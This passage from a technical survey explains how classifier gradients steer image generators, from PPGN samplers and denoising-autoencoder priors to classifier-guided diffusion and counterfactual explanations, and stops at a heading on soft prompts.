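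Nguyen and colleagues' explanation is that a code taken from a photograph is already consistent from one part of the picture to another, while a search has to create that consistency. Each number in a convolutional code describes only one region, so the search can add robin features wherever they raise the score, and nothing determines how many robins the picture contains. The numbers in an fc6 code draw on the whole image and carry information about the number, size and position of objects, so changing the code alters all the pixels in a coordinated way.

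They also suggest that convolutional codes are harder to search because they are much longer. This explanation fits the third layer, whose codes have about 65,000 numbers, better than pool5, whose codes have 9,216, little more than twice the length of an fc6 code. With the same classifier throughout, replacing the generator turned scattered fragments into whole objects, which supports the suspicion that the images' coherence comes at least partly from the generator. Nguyen and colleagues tried to separate the generator's influence from the classifier's by retraining classifiers on altered photographs.

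They also checked whether the generator was reproducing photographs from its training set. For each synthetic image in a sample, they found the closest training photograph of the same class, both in pixels and in the activations of each of the classifier's eight layers, and saw no sign of copying.

A generator of this kind constrains the images only loosely. *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity*, a neuroscience paper that uses the same generator, notes that an ordinary GAN learns from codes drawn at random from its whole code space, whereas this one learned only from codes that photographs produce, so other codes can yield arbitrary patterns. Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, compared it with BigGAN, a later GAN that produces photorealistic objects. They compared each generator's images with ImageNet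 photographs using the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is computed from the statistics of image features and is lower for more similar sets. BigGAN scored 10 and the older generator scored 197. But the older generator reconstructed given photographs much more faithfully, while BigGAN tended to output an object whatever the target was.

The generator can produce a very wide range of images, but only some of its codes produce anything like a photograph. A sampler needs a prior that favors those codes. Apart from clipping, DGN-AM has only the Gaussian prior implied by its L2 penalty. It also adds no noise, and searches from different starting points often produced nearly the same image.

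### How denoising gives a prior gradient

An autoencoder is a network that encodes its input and then reconstructs it. A denoising autoencoder receives a noisy image, $\tilde x=x+\sigma z$, where $z$ is standard Gaussian noise, and learns to return the clean image $x$. Its output $R(\tilde x)$ minimizes the expected squared error when it equals the average of all the clean images that could have led to $\tilde x$, each weighted by its probability given $\tilde x$. Plausible images get more weight, so the correction $R(\tilde x)-\tilde x$ points towards them.

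A short calculation makes this exact. The noisy images have the density

$$p_\sigma(\tilde x)=\int p(x)\,N(\tilde x;x,\sigma^2 I)\,dx$$

which is the original density with some blur. Differentiating the Gaussian with respect to $\tilde x$ multiplies it by $(x-\tilde x)/\sigma^2$, so

$$\nabla p_\sigma(\tilde x)=\int p(x)\,N(\tilde x;x,\sigma^2 I)\,\frac{x-\tilde x}{\sigma^2}\,dx$$

Now divide both sides by $p_\sigma(\tilde x)$. The left side becomes the gradient of $\log p_\sigma$. On the right, the integral becomes an average over the clean images that could have produced $\tilde x$, and the average of $x$ is exactly what the ideal autoencoder returns. The result is

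$$\nabla\log p_\sigma(\tilde x)=\frac{R(\tilde x)-\tilde x}{\sigma^2}$$

Alain and Bengio (2012), in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*, proved that the blur stops mattering as the noise shrinks:

$$R(x)=x+\sigma^2\,\frac{\partial\log p(x)}{\partial x}+o(\sigma^2)\quad\text{as }\sigma\to 0$$

Pascal Vincent had earlier connected denoising to the prior gradient for autoencoders of a particular form. Alain and Bengio's theorem holds for any architecture, provided the network has enough capacity and data.

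For the one-dimensional prior $N(0,1)$, the true gradient is $-x$. The ideal denoiser shrinks its input to $x/(1+\sigma^2)$, so the estimated gradient is $-x/(1+\sigma^2)$. The estimate is about 1% too weak with $\sigma=0.1$ and half the true value with $\sigma=1$.

In practice the noise can also be too small. The autoencoder is then never trained on inputs far from the data, so its corrections there are unreliable. Alain and Bengio trained autoencoders on points along a spiral. Near the spiral the corrections pointed back to it, but a poorly trained network also had spurious density peaks away from the data, where a sampler could get stuck. Large noise covers more of the space but makes the density blurrier.

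Alain and Bengio kept the accept-or-reject step of Metropolis–Hastings. The acceptance ratio depends only on the difference in $\log p$ between two points, which they approximated by adding up the autoencoder's gradient estimates along the line between them. They tried this on artificial data with ten dimensions. An image sampler would have to run the autoencoder at many points for every proposal. A learned correction also may not be the exact gradient of any function, in which case the estimated difference depends on the path between the points.

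### From pixels to codes

PPGNs put the autoencoder's correction into the three-term update. For a sampler that works on codes, the update is

$$h_{t+1}=h_t+\epsilon_1\left(R(h_t)-h_t\right)+\epsilon_2\,\frac{\partial\log p(y=c\,|\,G(h_t))}{\partial h_t}+\epsilon_3 z_t$$

The constant $\sigma^2$ has moved into $\epsilon_1$. Nguyen and colleagues tested four main variants, which differ in what the autoencoder $R$ denoises and how.

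| Variant | Path through the autoencoder | Training noise (standard deviation) | $\epsilon_1,\ \epsilon_2,\ \epsilon_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPGN-x | image → first-layer features → image | 25.6 on pixels | $1,\ 10^5,\ 25.6$ |
| PPGN-h | code → 500 numbers → code | 1 on codes | $10^{-5},\ 1,\ 10^{-5}$ |
| Joint PPGN-h | code → image → code | 1 on pixels, 4 on pool5, 1 on codes | $10^{-5},\ 1$, noise as in training |
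| Noiseless Joint PPGN-h | code → image → code | none | $10^{-5},\ 1,\ 10^{-17}$ |

**PPGN-x** models images directly and has no generator, so the update runs on $x$ instead of $h$. Its autoencoder is a small convolutional network trained on unlabelled ImageNet photographs for 25,000 steps. With $\epsilon_1=1$, each step of the sampler replaces the image with its denoised version, then adds the class gradient and fresh noise. The images grew blurrier as sampling continued, which suggests a poor model of $p(x)$. They also changed only slightly over hundreds of steps.

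Earlier research had found that sampling chains move more freely among the abstract features of a network's higher layers than among pixels, so the later variants go back to the fc6 code and its generator. Since each code yields exactly one image, the sampler's target is $p(h)\,p(y=c\,|\,G(h))$, and the autoencoder now models which codes are plausible.

**PPGN-h** does this with a separate network of fully connected layers, which compresses a noisy fc6 code to 500 numbers and expands it again. The noise is about 10% of the average fc6 activation. The chain moved faster than in pixel space, but the samples looked much like those of DGN-AM and were no more varied. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the autoencoder had learned a poor model of the codes. It is trained only on the codes, which are lists of 4,096 numbers, so it can't make use of the images they describe.

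**Joint PPGN-h** provides that help by making the autoencoder go through an image. The generator turns the code into a picture, and the encoder reads a code back from it:

$$R(h)=E(G(h))$$

To make this a proper denoising autoencoder, Nguyen and colleagues kept the encoder fixed and retrained the generator with noise on the code and a fourth loss, $\|E(G(h))-h\|^2$, for the error in the recovered code. They also added noise to the image and the pool5 features, hoping to make the generator more robust. With noise in all three places, the system amounts to three overlapping denoising autoencoders. This sampler moved between different pictures much faster than the previous variants and gave better images. More noise made training unstable.

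**Noiseless Joint PPGN-h** came from testing which of these ingredients mattered. It drops the training noise and the loss on the recovered code, leaving the pixel, pool5 and adversarial losses of Dosovitskiy and Brox. Its generator is therefore trained as in DGN-AM, and the only addition is the correction $E(G(h))-h$, which needs no new network. This variant produced the best images of all, and Nguyen and colleagues used it for their main results. Its chain moved slightly more slowly than Joint PPGN-h's but far faster than DGN-AM's.

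### What the ablations showed

Nguyen and colleagues compared losses by passing the codes of real photographs through differently trained generators, without any sampling, and judging the reconstructions by eye. Removing the adversarial loss made the images blurrier. For the feature loss, matching pool5 worked better than matching fc6 or both together. Their explanation is that fc6 features are abstract, so matching them constrains fine detail less.

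Training noise did not help the reconstructions. No version with a different noise level, or with noise added to one variable or several, reconstructed photographs visibly better than the original Joint PPGN-h. In the noiseless variant, adding more noise during sampling often made the images worse without necessarily speeding up the chain.

The weight of the prior term, $\epsilon_1$, mattered a great deal. Nguyen and colleagues started chains from the code of a real photograph, with "planetarium" as the target class. With $\epsilon_1=0$, the chain stayed at nearly the same picture. With small positive values, it moved from one planetarium to another. When $\epsilon_1$ was too large, the prior term outweighed the class gradient and the chain drifted among pictures of no particular class.

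This result is odd because a Langevin sampler is supposed to explore by adding noise, and noise with a standard deviation of $10^{-17}$ can hardly move it. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can't register the addition of $10^{-17}$ to a number near 1. The autoencoder's correction must therefore be moving the chain. The best PPGN is thus far from the theory of how to sample from $p(h)\,p(y=c\,|\,G(h))$, and its varied images don't show that it visits each kind of picture as often as this distribution requires.

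The weights in PPGN-h are similarly lopsided. Its training noise has $\sigma=1$, so $\epsilon_1$ is the weight of the prior gradient. Taken at face value, the weights give a guidance strength $\epsilon_2/\epsilon_1$ of 100,000, compared with 1 in Bayes' theorem, and noise about 450 times smaller than the value that would match $\epsilon_1$. The prior can still have some influence, because the log-softmax gradient shrinks towards zero as the class probability approaches 100%, and even a tiny prior term can then shift the code. The classifier should therefore assign most samples to their class with near certainty, and the samples should include few of the doubtful cases that a correct sampler would produce.

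### Why the noiseless version works

Alain and Bengio's theorem doesn't cover the best variant, which is the noiseless one. The theorem requires noise during training and a squared-error loss on whatever the autoencoder reconstructs. The noiseless variant has neither for its codes, so nothing guarantees that $E(G(h))-h$ is a prior gradient.

It does seem to behave like one. Nguyen and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the codes of real photographs and found that the generator still produced good images with noise of up to 20% of the average fc6 activation. An implausible code can therefore yield a realistic picture, and encoding that picture gives a code that belongs to something realistic. They suggest three possible reasons:

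- The generator and the encoder did not train together, so they could not develop a private code that only works without noise.
- An fc6 code describes a picture's overall content, which small disturbances hardly affect.
- The adversarial loss pushes images towards the most typical kinds of photograph, so many neighbouring codes may lead to similar pictures.

Further evidence comes from Dosovitskiy and Brox, who repeatedly encoded their reconstructions and found that the codes of real photographs barely changed.

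Nguyen and colleagues also ask why their images were better than those of other generative models of the time, and part of their answer is the combination of losses. In theory, the best discriminator for a given generator is

$$D(x)=\frac{p_{data}(x)}{p_{data}(x)+p_{model}(x)}$$

so the adversarial loss moves each image to where photographs are common and the generator's own images are rare. This sharpens the pictures. On its own, however, adversarial training often leaves whole kinds of image out, because the generator can satisfy the discriminator with a few convincing types. The pixel and feature losses counteract this by requiring the generator to reconstruct every training photograph.

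The other part is the code, which comes from an encoder that learned its features from a million labelled photographs. Nguyen and colleagues hypothesise that this training makes the codes meaningful and easy to build a generator on, and they propose testing the idea with codes from random or shallow features. *Gradient-free activation maximization for identifying effective stimuli* (2019) suggests that class scores vary in a simple, perhaps locally linear way across these codes because classifiers and the generator have similar internal features.

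A generator may not need labels to produce realistic texture. Dosovitskiy and Brox trained one version of their generator with a randomly initialised encoder and a comparator that had learned from unlabelled video, and its samples looked much like those from the other versions. But they drew those samples without a target class, so the experiment doesn't show whether a code obtained without labels would work for class-specific images.

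The labelled encoder complicates the study of a classifier. When the condition network is the same AlexNet that supplied the encoder, AlexNet's last two layers compute the class score of a generated image from $E(G(h))$. Since $E(G(h))$ is close to $h$ for plausible codes, the search is nearly equivalent to choosing an fc6 activation to which those two layers give a high class score, then using the generator to turn it into an image. In this case, the prior in the Bayesian formula was built from the classifier's own features.

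### Swapping the condition network

The encoder and the condition network can also be different networks. The condition network can be any network that takes an image and gives a differentiable score, not only a classifier.

Nguyen and colleagues first tested this with DGN-AM, using an AlexNet that another group had trained on 2.5 million photographs from MIT Places, which has 205 scene classes. The generator had been trained only on ImageNet, whose classes are mostly objects. The search still produced recognisable scenes, including ballrooms, jail cells and picnic areas, and the PPGN later did the same for classes such as "alley" and "hotel room". Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to fc6 features being general enough to cover natural images well beyond the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Photographs of objects have rooms and streets in the background, so the scenes weren't entirely new to the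 generator, but the test does show that the Places classifier could steer it to arrangements that had no class in its training data. The Places classifier and the network that supplied the fc6 features both had the AlexNet architecture, and image quality fell when the classifier's architecture was very different.

A captioning network takes the idea further. Nguyen and colleagues attached LRCN, a network that describes an image one word at a time and that had learned from photographs with written captions. The condition $y$ is then a whole sentence $w_1,\dots,w_n$, and its log-probability is a sum over the words:

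$$\log p(y|x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(w_i\,|\,w_1,\dots,w_{i-1},x)$$

The gradient of this sum replaces the class gradient, which turns the PPGN into a text-to-image system without further training. Captions for a red car and a blue car gave suitably different images, as did captions for oranges and for a pile of oranges. The system could also produce a "silhouette" or "tarmac", which are not ImageNet classes. The images were worse than those for single classes, and some captions failed altogether. One possible reason is that a caption has 10 to 15 words, whose gradients may conflict.

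Hidden units can also serve as the condition. One unit in AlexNet's fifth layer was already known to respond to faces, and the PPGN's images for it included human faces, dog faces, masks, and houses whose windows resemble eye sockets. To decide which samples to keep, Nguyen and colleagues turned the unit's activation into something like a probability by taking a softmax over all the units that cover the same position in the image.

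Several conditions can also apply at once, since each adds a term to the energy. To fill in a missing 100 × 100 patch of a photograph, Nguyen and colleagues combined the class gradient with a penalty for differences between the generated image and the remaining pixels. The fc6 code holds little local detail, so the patch often contained a sensible object that didn't quite match its surroundings. The penalty improved the match.

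When DGN-AM targeted two classes at once, simply adding their scores worked less well, because the search often raised only the easier one. A penalty on the difference between the two activations kept them balanced. Targeting "American lobster" and "candles" produced a picture of people eating lobster.

Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019) used the same generator to study real neurons, for which no gradient is available. In *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, they used a genetic algorithm to search the generator's codes for images that excited neurons in the visual cortex of six monkeys. The neurons' responses to the synthetic images changed significantly in 45 of 46 experiments, generally rising as the images evolved.

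## Steering a diffusion model with a classifier's gradient

A denoising autoencoder is trained at a single noise strength. If the noise is weak, its gradients are unreliable far from real images, and if the noise is strong, the prior it learns is blurred. Diffusion models avoid this trade-off by learning to denoise at every strength. Sampling starts with very strong noise, where the gradient of the blurred density is reliable, and moves to weaker noise as a picture takes shape. The classifier's gradient for the chosen class can be added at each step, so the method can still combine the image prior and the classifier as a product. However, for most of the process the picture is too noisy for an ordinary classifier to recognise.

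### One guided step

To make a training example at noise level $t$, one mixes a clean photograph $x_0$ with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 at the lowest level to nearly 0 at the highest, $T$, where only noise remains. A network $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$ learns to predict $\epsilon$. The calculation that turned an autoencoder's correction into a prior gradient also works here, and gives the prior gradient, or score, of the noisy images:

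$$\nabla\log p_t(x_t)=-\frac{\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}$$

Sampling runs through the levels in reverse. At each level the model supplies the mean $\mu$ and variance $\Sigma$ of a Gaussian, and the program draws the slightly cleaner image $x_{t-1}$ from it. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, made this procedure class-specific on the scale of ImageNet by shifting the mean:

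$$x_{t-1}\sim N(\mu+s\,\Sigma g,\;\Sigma),\qquad g=\nabla_{x_t}\log p(y=c\,|\,x_t)$$

The shift comes from Bayes' theorem. A guided step should sample from the Gaussian multiplied by the class probability. If the logarithm of that probability is nearly a straight line across the small region the Gaussian covers, the logarithm of the product is, up to a constant,

$$-\tfrac12(x-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)+(x-\mu)^\top g$$

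Completing the square gives a Gaussian with the same variance and mean $\mu+\Sigma g$. The approximation improves as the steps get smaller. The factor $s$ is the guidance strength.

This is close to the three-term update. If $\beta_t$ is the variance of the noise that separates level $t$ from the level below, the weights are roughly $\beta_t$ on the prior gradient, $s\beta_t$ on the class gradient and $\sqrt{\beta_t}$ on the fresh noise. A Langevin chain with the same amount of noise would give the prior gradient a weight of only $\beta_t/2$. The additional $\beta_t/2$ carries the image down to the next noise level. Samplers that add no fresh noise instead include the class gradient in the noise prediction, replacing $\epsilon_\theta$ with $\epsilon_\theta-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,g$.

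With perfect networks, tiny steps and $s=1$, the finished images follow $p(x)\,p(y=c|x)$. For other strengths they generally don't follow $p(x)\,p(y=c|x)^s$, as Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, show for a deterministic sampler. The reason is that the class probability of a noisy image is an average over the clean images that could lie behind it:

$$p(y=c\,|\,x_t)=\int p(y=c\,|\,x_0)\,p(x_0\,|\,x_t)\,dx_0$$

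Sampling from the target with strength $s$ requires the average of $p(y=c|x_0)^s$, but the sampler averages $p(y=c|x_0)$ first and then raises the result to the power $s$. The proof that tilting gives the smallest departure from the prior therefore doesn't automatically apply to a strongly guided diffusion model.

### Classifiers trained for the purpose

Dhariwal and Nichol trained their own classifier to steer the diffusion model, using ImageNet photographs with the same range of noise as the diffusion model's training images. The classifier used the first half of the diffusion model's architecture.

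At $s=1$, the classifier gave the finished samples a probability of around 50% for the intended class, but they didn't look like it. At $s=10$, the probabilities rose to nearly 100%, and a run for "Pembroke Welsh corgi" produced recognisable corgis. The FID (lower is better) was 26.2 without guidance, 33.0 at $s=1$ and 12.0 at $s=10$, although the stronger guidance reduced variety somewhat. The result at $s=1$ suggests that even when a classifier is trained on noisy images, following its gradients can raise its score without producing the object.

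These samples can reveal something about the classifier that Dhariwal and Nichol trained, but they are poor evidence about an existing classifier, such as one a hospital uses to sort scans. Retraining that classifier on noisy scans would produce a different network, which might rely on different features to make its decisions.

Classifier-free guidance, the method that Ho and Salimans introduced in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022), involves no separate classifier at all. A single diffusion model learns with the label present in most training steps and blank in the rest, often a tenth. The sampler then combines its two scores:

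$$\omega\,\nabla\log p_t(x_t|c)+(1-\omega)\,\nabla\log p_t(x_t)$$

The difference between the scores acts as the gradient of an implicit classifier, but that classifier is part of the diffusion model. An image of a llama made this way shows what the diffusion model associates with the word "llama". Whenever the diffusion model receives the label, the image may reflect these associations, even if a separate classifier is also steering. In *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022) therefore used a diffusion model without class labels, so that information about the target class had to come from a classifier.

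### An existing classifier and the clean-image estimate

An existing classifier needs a clean picture, and the diffusion model can estimate one at any moment. Solving the mixing equation for $x_0$, with the predicted noise in place of the true noise, gives

$$\hat x_0(x_t)=\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

The sampler applies the classifier to $\hat x_0$ and uses $\nabla_{x_t}\log p(y=c\,|\,\hat x_0(x_t))$ as the class gradient. Augustin and colleagues took this technique from Blended Diffusion, a system for editing images to match a text description.

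For an ideal model, $\hat x_0$ is the average of all the clean images that could have produced $x_t$ when noise was added. The correct procedure would classify each of those images and average the probabilities, but the shortcut classifies only the average image. The two agree when the possible clean images are nearly identical. This is a good assumption late in the sampling process but a bad one early on, when the average is a blur that may resemble none of them.

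The earlier one-dimensional example shows the size of the error. The prior is $N(0,1)$ and the class probability rises steeply around $x=1$. Suppose $\bar\alpha_t=0.5$ and the noisy value is 0. The clean values behind it have an average of 0 and a variance of 0.5, and about 8% of them exceed 1. Averaging the classifier's output over them gives a class probability of 11.6%, with a gradient of 1.41. The shortcut of applying the classifier to their average gives 1.8%, with a gradient of 2.78, so it underestimates the probability by a factor of about six and roughly doubles the gradient.

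Since $\hat x_0$ depends on the diffusion model, the gradient has to pass back through that model as well as the classifier. This takes a lot of memory, and it also means that the prior filters the class gradient. For an ideal denoiser, the derivative of $\hat x_0$ is proportional to the covariance of the possible clean images, so the filtered gradient favors changes that occur among those images and excludes any that never do. With real networks, the filter still leaves too many adversarial patterns, which are tiny, meaningless-looking changes that alter a classifier's output.

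The estimate still makes a large difference. Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, tested it by editing 300 ImageNet photographs towards related classes, such as cheetah to leopard. They added noise to each photograph up to the halfway level and guided the denoising from there. ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional classifier, assigned 95% of its edited images to the target class with the clean-image estimate and 37% without it. For a Swin transformer, the share fell from 90% to 35%. For AlexNet, it fell by only eight percentage points, which Väth and colleagues tentatively attribute to the model's small capacity and the few features it could learn.

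### Unstable and adversarial gradients

Ordinary classifiers give poor gradients for two reasons. One is that noisy images are unlike anything in their training data. Vaeth (also spelled Väth), Kumar and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers*. They used two small networks that recognised female faces in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. One was trained on clean photographs and the other on noisy ones. The accuracy of the network trained on clean photographs dropped to chance within the first quarter of the noise levels.

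They also measured how much the gradient changes between neighbouring levels, using the same noise pattern at both:

$$S_g=\frac{\|\nabla f(x_t)-\nabla f(x_{t-1})\|}{\|x_t-x_{t-1}\|}$$

A high value means that the classifier's gradient changes direction sharply from one step to the next. The network trained on clean photographs had much higher values than the one trained on noisy images. Applying the first network to the estimate of the clean image restored most of its accuracy and made its gradient steadier, though still less steady than the other network's.

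The other reason is that an ordinary classifier's score can rise sharply through changes that people can't see, which would be true even if every estimate were a perfect photograph. The class gradient points towards these changes because they raise the score most for their size. When Augustin and colleagues guided edits with a Swin transformer applied to clean-image estimates, the pictures hardly changed. The transformer classified one edited photograph of a ladybird as a weevil with 99% probability, although no weevil had appeared. A diffusion prior can't easily prevent this, since a photograph with an invisible perturbation looks as plausible as the original.

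### Borrowing gradients from a robust classifier

An adversarially robust classifier is trained on images altered to mislead it, so small perturbations affect it less. To change its output, a sampler usually has to change something visible. Augustin and colleagues got realistic edits when they used such a classifier as the condition network. Vaeth and colleagues use "robust" differently, to describe a network trained on diffusion noise.

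But those images explain the robust classifier, which may differ greatly from the one people want to understand. In Väth and colleagues' comparison, the robust network was 57.9% accurate on ImageNet, compared with 87.8% for ConvNeXt.

Augustin and colleagues therefore also tried using the robust classifier as a helper. Let $v$ be the gradient of the condition network and $w$ the gradient of the helper. Their method finds the direction closest to $w$ among those within 30° of $v$, a set that forms a cone. If $w$ is already inside the cone, the sampler uses $w$ and discards $v$. Otherwise it moves along the edge of the cone, in the direction

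$$u=\cos 30^\circ\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}+\sin 30^\circ\,\frac{w_\perp}{\|w_\perp\|}$$

where $w_\perp$ is the part of $w$ perpendicular to $v$. A small step in this direction still raises the score of the condition network. With the cone projection, the Swin transformer's edits showed visible features of the target class.

Those features may come from the helper. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (Farid, Schrodi and colleagues, 2023) reports that the helper confounds explanations made this way. Whenever the two gradients are more than 30° apart, the sampler moves along the edge of the cone, with weights of 0.87 on the condition network's direction and 0.5 on a direction from the helper. The first part is longer, but if it consists mostly of invisible changes, the second can still determine what people see.

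Väth and colleagues tested this by including an AlexNet with random weights, which has learned nothing. They evaluated every edited image with the condition network and several other trained classifiers. An adversarial pattern made for one network should not easily mislead the others.

| Condition network | In target class by its own verdict, with projection | Same, without | In target class by other networks' verdicts, with projection | Same, without |
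|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 95% | 83% | 28–54% | 1–20% |
| Swin transformer | 90% | 71% | 30–64% | 1–28% |
| AlexNet | 99% | 98% | 32–43% | 3–10% |
| AlexNet, random weights | 0% | 0% | 14–23% | 0–4% |
| Robust ResNet-50 (the helper) | 84% | 84% | 66–76% | 65–76% |

When a random network replaced the classifier under study, another classifier still assigned up to 23% of the images to the target class. The content of those images must have come from the helper. Väth and colleagues recommend discarding images that the condition network itself doesn't assign to the target class, which would remove all of the random network's images. This check wouldn't be enough for a trained network, which may assign an image to the target class because of invisible changes while the visible ones come from the helper.

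However, the trained networks also influence the images. With projection and the same helper, the Swin transformer accepted 54% of the images guided by ConvNeXt but only 14% of those guided by the random network. Cone-projected images are best read as reflecting the influence of two classifiers, in unmeasured proportions that vary from image to image.

### Filtering, repeating and averaging

Augustin and colleagues suggested looking for another way to clean up the gradient, and later methods do without a robust helper. One approach runs the diffusion process on a compressed code of the image, and a decoder fills in the fine detail. Farid and colleagues found that following the class gradient directly in such a code space produced only imperceptible changes, but that adding a diffusion model of the codes made the changes more meaningful, even without altering the classifier's gradient.

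The method can also use a consensus filter, which relies on the implicit classifier of a diffusion model that accepts labels. At each position in the code, the filter compares the implicit classifier's gradient with the condition network's gradient. If the angle between them exceeds a threshold, the filter sets the condition network's gradient to zero there. On ImageNet, the unfiltered method changed a ResNet-50's output to the target in 98.4% of cases, with an FID of 21.7. The filtered version succeeded in 83.1% of cases, with an FID of 14.0.

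The filter can only remove parts of the classifier's gradient, so everything that remains comes from the classifier. But the diffusion model determines which parts remain. If a classifier recognises llamas partly by fences, the filter keeps the fence only if the diffusion model also associates fences with llamas, which it may well do if both networks learned from the same photographs. An association peculiar to the classifier, which could be the more interesting discovery, would tend to disappear. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (Luu, Le and colleagues, 2025) also prunes the classifier's gradient, and chooses where to edit with algorithms that highlight the image regions behind a decision. The selection then depends more on the classifier under study, provided the highlighting is accurate.

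Repeated denoising leaves the classifier's gradient alone and gives the prior more chances to respond to it. Universal guidance, a method by Bansal and colleagues, uses this technique, and a related method called FreeDoM has a similar one. After a guided step from level $t$ to level $t-1$, the sampler adds enough noise to return to level $t$,

$$x_t=\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_{t-1}+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,z$$

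where $\alpha_t=1-\beta_t$ and $z$ is fresh noise, and takes the guided step again. Each round applies the class gradient to a slightly different noisy image. A push that depends on one particular noise pattern should average out over the rounds, while a consistent push accumulates and the diffusion model adapts the rest of the picture to it. No second classifier takes part, so the method stays faithful to the original. For the same reason it offers no protection against an adversarial direction that the classifier favours in every round.

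Vaeth and colleagues average the gradients over the whole sampling run instead. They apply the classifier to the clean-image estimate, compute its gradient $g$, and guide with a running average:

$$\nu_{\text{new}}=0.99\,\nu_{\text{old}}+0.01\,g$$

The average starts at zero, and the usual correction for this is deliberately omitted. After 100 steps, the weights of all the gradients add up to only 63%, so guidance is weak at the beginning, when the clean-image estimate is least reliable. On noisy versions of real photographs, the averaging made the gradient about as steady as that of a noise-trained classifier, especially at the lower noise levels. A version modelled on the Adam optimiser, which divides the average by the recent size of the gradient, made the gradient less steady at high noise levels and degraded the images faster as the guidance strength rose.

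They tested the method on three collections. The table's class FID compares the generated images with real images of the target class only, while the ordinary FID compares them with the whole collection.

| Collection and target | Images generated | Assigned to target class | Class FID | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, female faces | 50,176 | high | 13.9 | 29.4 |
| SportBalls, baseballs, without guidance | 50,176 | 29.6% | 155.2 | 54.4 |
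| SportBalls, baseballs, with guidance | 50,176 | 91.1% | 18.5 | 69.6 |
| CelebA-HQ, female faces | 1,024 | over 99% | 7.5 lower than without guidance | 5.1 higher than without guidance |

SportBalls is a synthetic dataset of three kinds of ball on a white background. On CelebA, the class FID was better than the best result from a classifier trained on noisy images. With neither the clean-image estimate nor the averaging, the classifier pushed the sampling process so far off course that it produced no usable images. The process worked with the estimate alone, so the averaging is a refinement.

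The share of images assigned to the target class is weak evidence, because the same classifier steered the sampling and would also assign adversarial images to that class. The class FID is more convincing, since it shows that the images moved closer to real photographs of the class. Still, each problem has only two or three easily distinguished classes, and the classifiers are all one small type of network. The method has not been tested on ImageNet classifiers, whose gradients Augustin and colleagues had so much trouble using.

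The averaged gradient involves no other classifier, but it belongs to a smoothed version of the original. Averaging cancels pushes that change direction from step to step, even if the classifier would respond to them in a finished picture, and leaves what the classifier favours consistently across about a hundred noise levels. This probably favours large, simple features over fine texture, so a classifier that relies on texture could look more sensible in these images than it is.

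### Matching a whole feature vector

A class score is a single number, so it leaves most of the picture to the prior. Shirahama, Yamashita and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Space Analysis by Guided Diffusion Model*, constrain the picture much more tightly. They take all the activations of a chosen layer for a real photograph, a feature vector $f_s$, and steer a diffusion model towards an image with the same vector. In place of the class score, the guidance uses the squared distance

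$$\|f(\hat x_0)-f_s\|^2$$

where $f$ is the network under study. The aim resembles that of Dosovitskiy and Brox, but nothing needs training. The image prior is Stable Diffusion, a public text-to-image model that works on compressed codes, with an empty prompt. The method scales the guidance gradient to the length of the model's noise prediction, clips extreme values and multiplies the result by four.

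The method relies heavily on repeated denoising. The sampler runs 1,000 rounds at each of the first five noise levels, which determine the layout, and eight at each of the remaining 995. The nearly 13,000 denoising steps per image take about two and a half hours on one graphics card. Shirahama and colleagues left out another part of universal guidance, which optimises the clean estimate directly, because it often corrupted the images.

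They tested the method on 200 photographs and two networks. One was the image encoder of CLIP, a model that places images and captions in a common space. The other was a ResNet-50 classifier, from which they took the layer before the class scores. For comparison, they searched the full collections, one with over a million images, for the real photograph with the closest features. For the ResNet-50, they also ran RCDM, a diffusion model trained to turn such features into images.

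| Average squared distance to the target features | CLIP encoder | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Guided images, best moment of each run | 0.076 | 8.6 |
| Guided images, end of each run | 0.25 | 24.4 |
| Closest other real photograph | about 1.27 | 70.7 |
| RCDM | not tested | 277.2 |

All 200 guided images for CLIP matched the target better than any other real photograph did, as did 195 of those for the ResNet-50. Three graduate students rated how well the images reproduced the originals, from 1 (no main object recognisable) to 4 (acceptably similar). The CLIP images averaged about 2.5, and around 90% of their ratings were 2 or higher. For the ResNet-50, 17% of the ratings were 1.

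High accuracy and middling pictures could have two explanations. Shirahama and colleagues suspect flaws in the networks. One image had almost exactly the CLIP features of a grey fox but showed no recognisable fox, which they take as a sign that CLIP has an immature concept of the animal. Alternatively, the guidance may have produced adversarial patterns that give the right features without the right content. The distances can't distinguish these explanations because the same network guided the search and measured the match. It could help to check whether the images also match the originals in the features of a second network that took no part in the guidance.

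When the features match closely in the ResNet-50, the class scores are also nearly the same, because the last layer computes them directly from those features. But the image shows everything the features retain, including details that may not affect the classifier's decision. One reconstruction kept the red parts of a tarantula's legs, so the features record the colour, but the classifier may not need it to recognise a tarantula.

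Captions provided the clearest case of guidance raising the score without producing the matching content. Shirahama and colleagues gave the sampler the CLIP features of a caption as its target. The resulting images had an average cosine similarity of 0.60 to their captions, compared with 0.25 for the photographs that the captions described, yet they looked nothing like those photographs. When the researchers rescaled the caption features to the typical length of image features, a few of the described objects became recognisable, but only barely. They conclude that CLIP places captions in a region where no real images lie. A sampler with such a target can keep improving its score only by making images less like real ones.

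## Searching over text prompts instead of images

An ordinary classifier's gradient can push a guided diffusion model towards invisible changes. With a text-to-image model, researchers can restrict the search by leaving the sampler alone and changing only the prompt until the images activate the chosen class or unit. A prompt can add visible content, such as a fence behind a llama, but it can hardly specify a perturbation pixel by pixel.

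### Soft prompts

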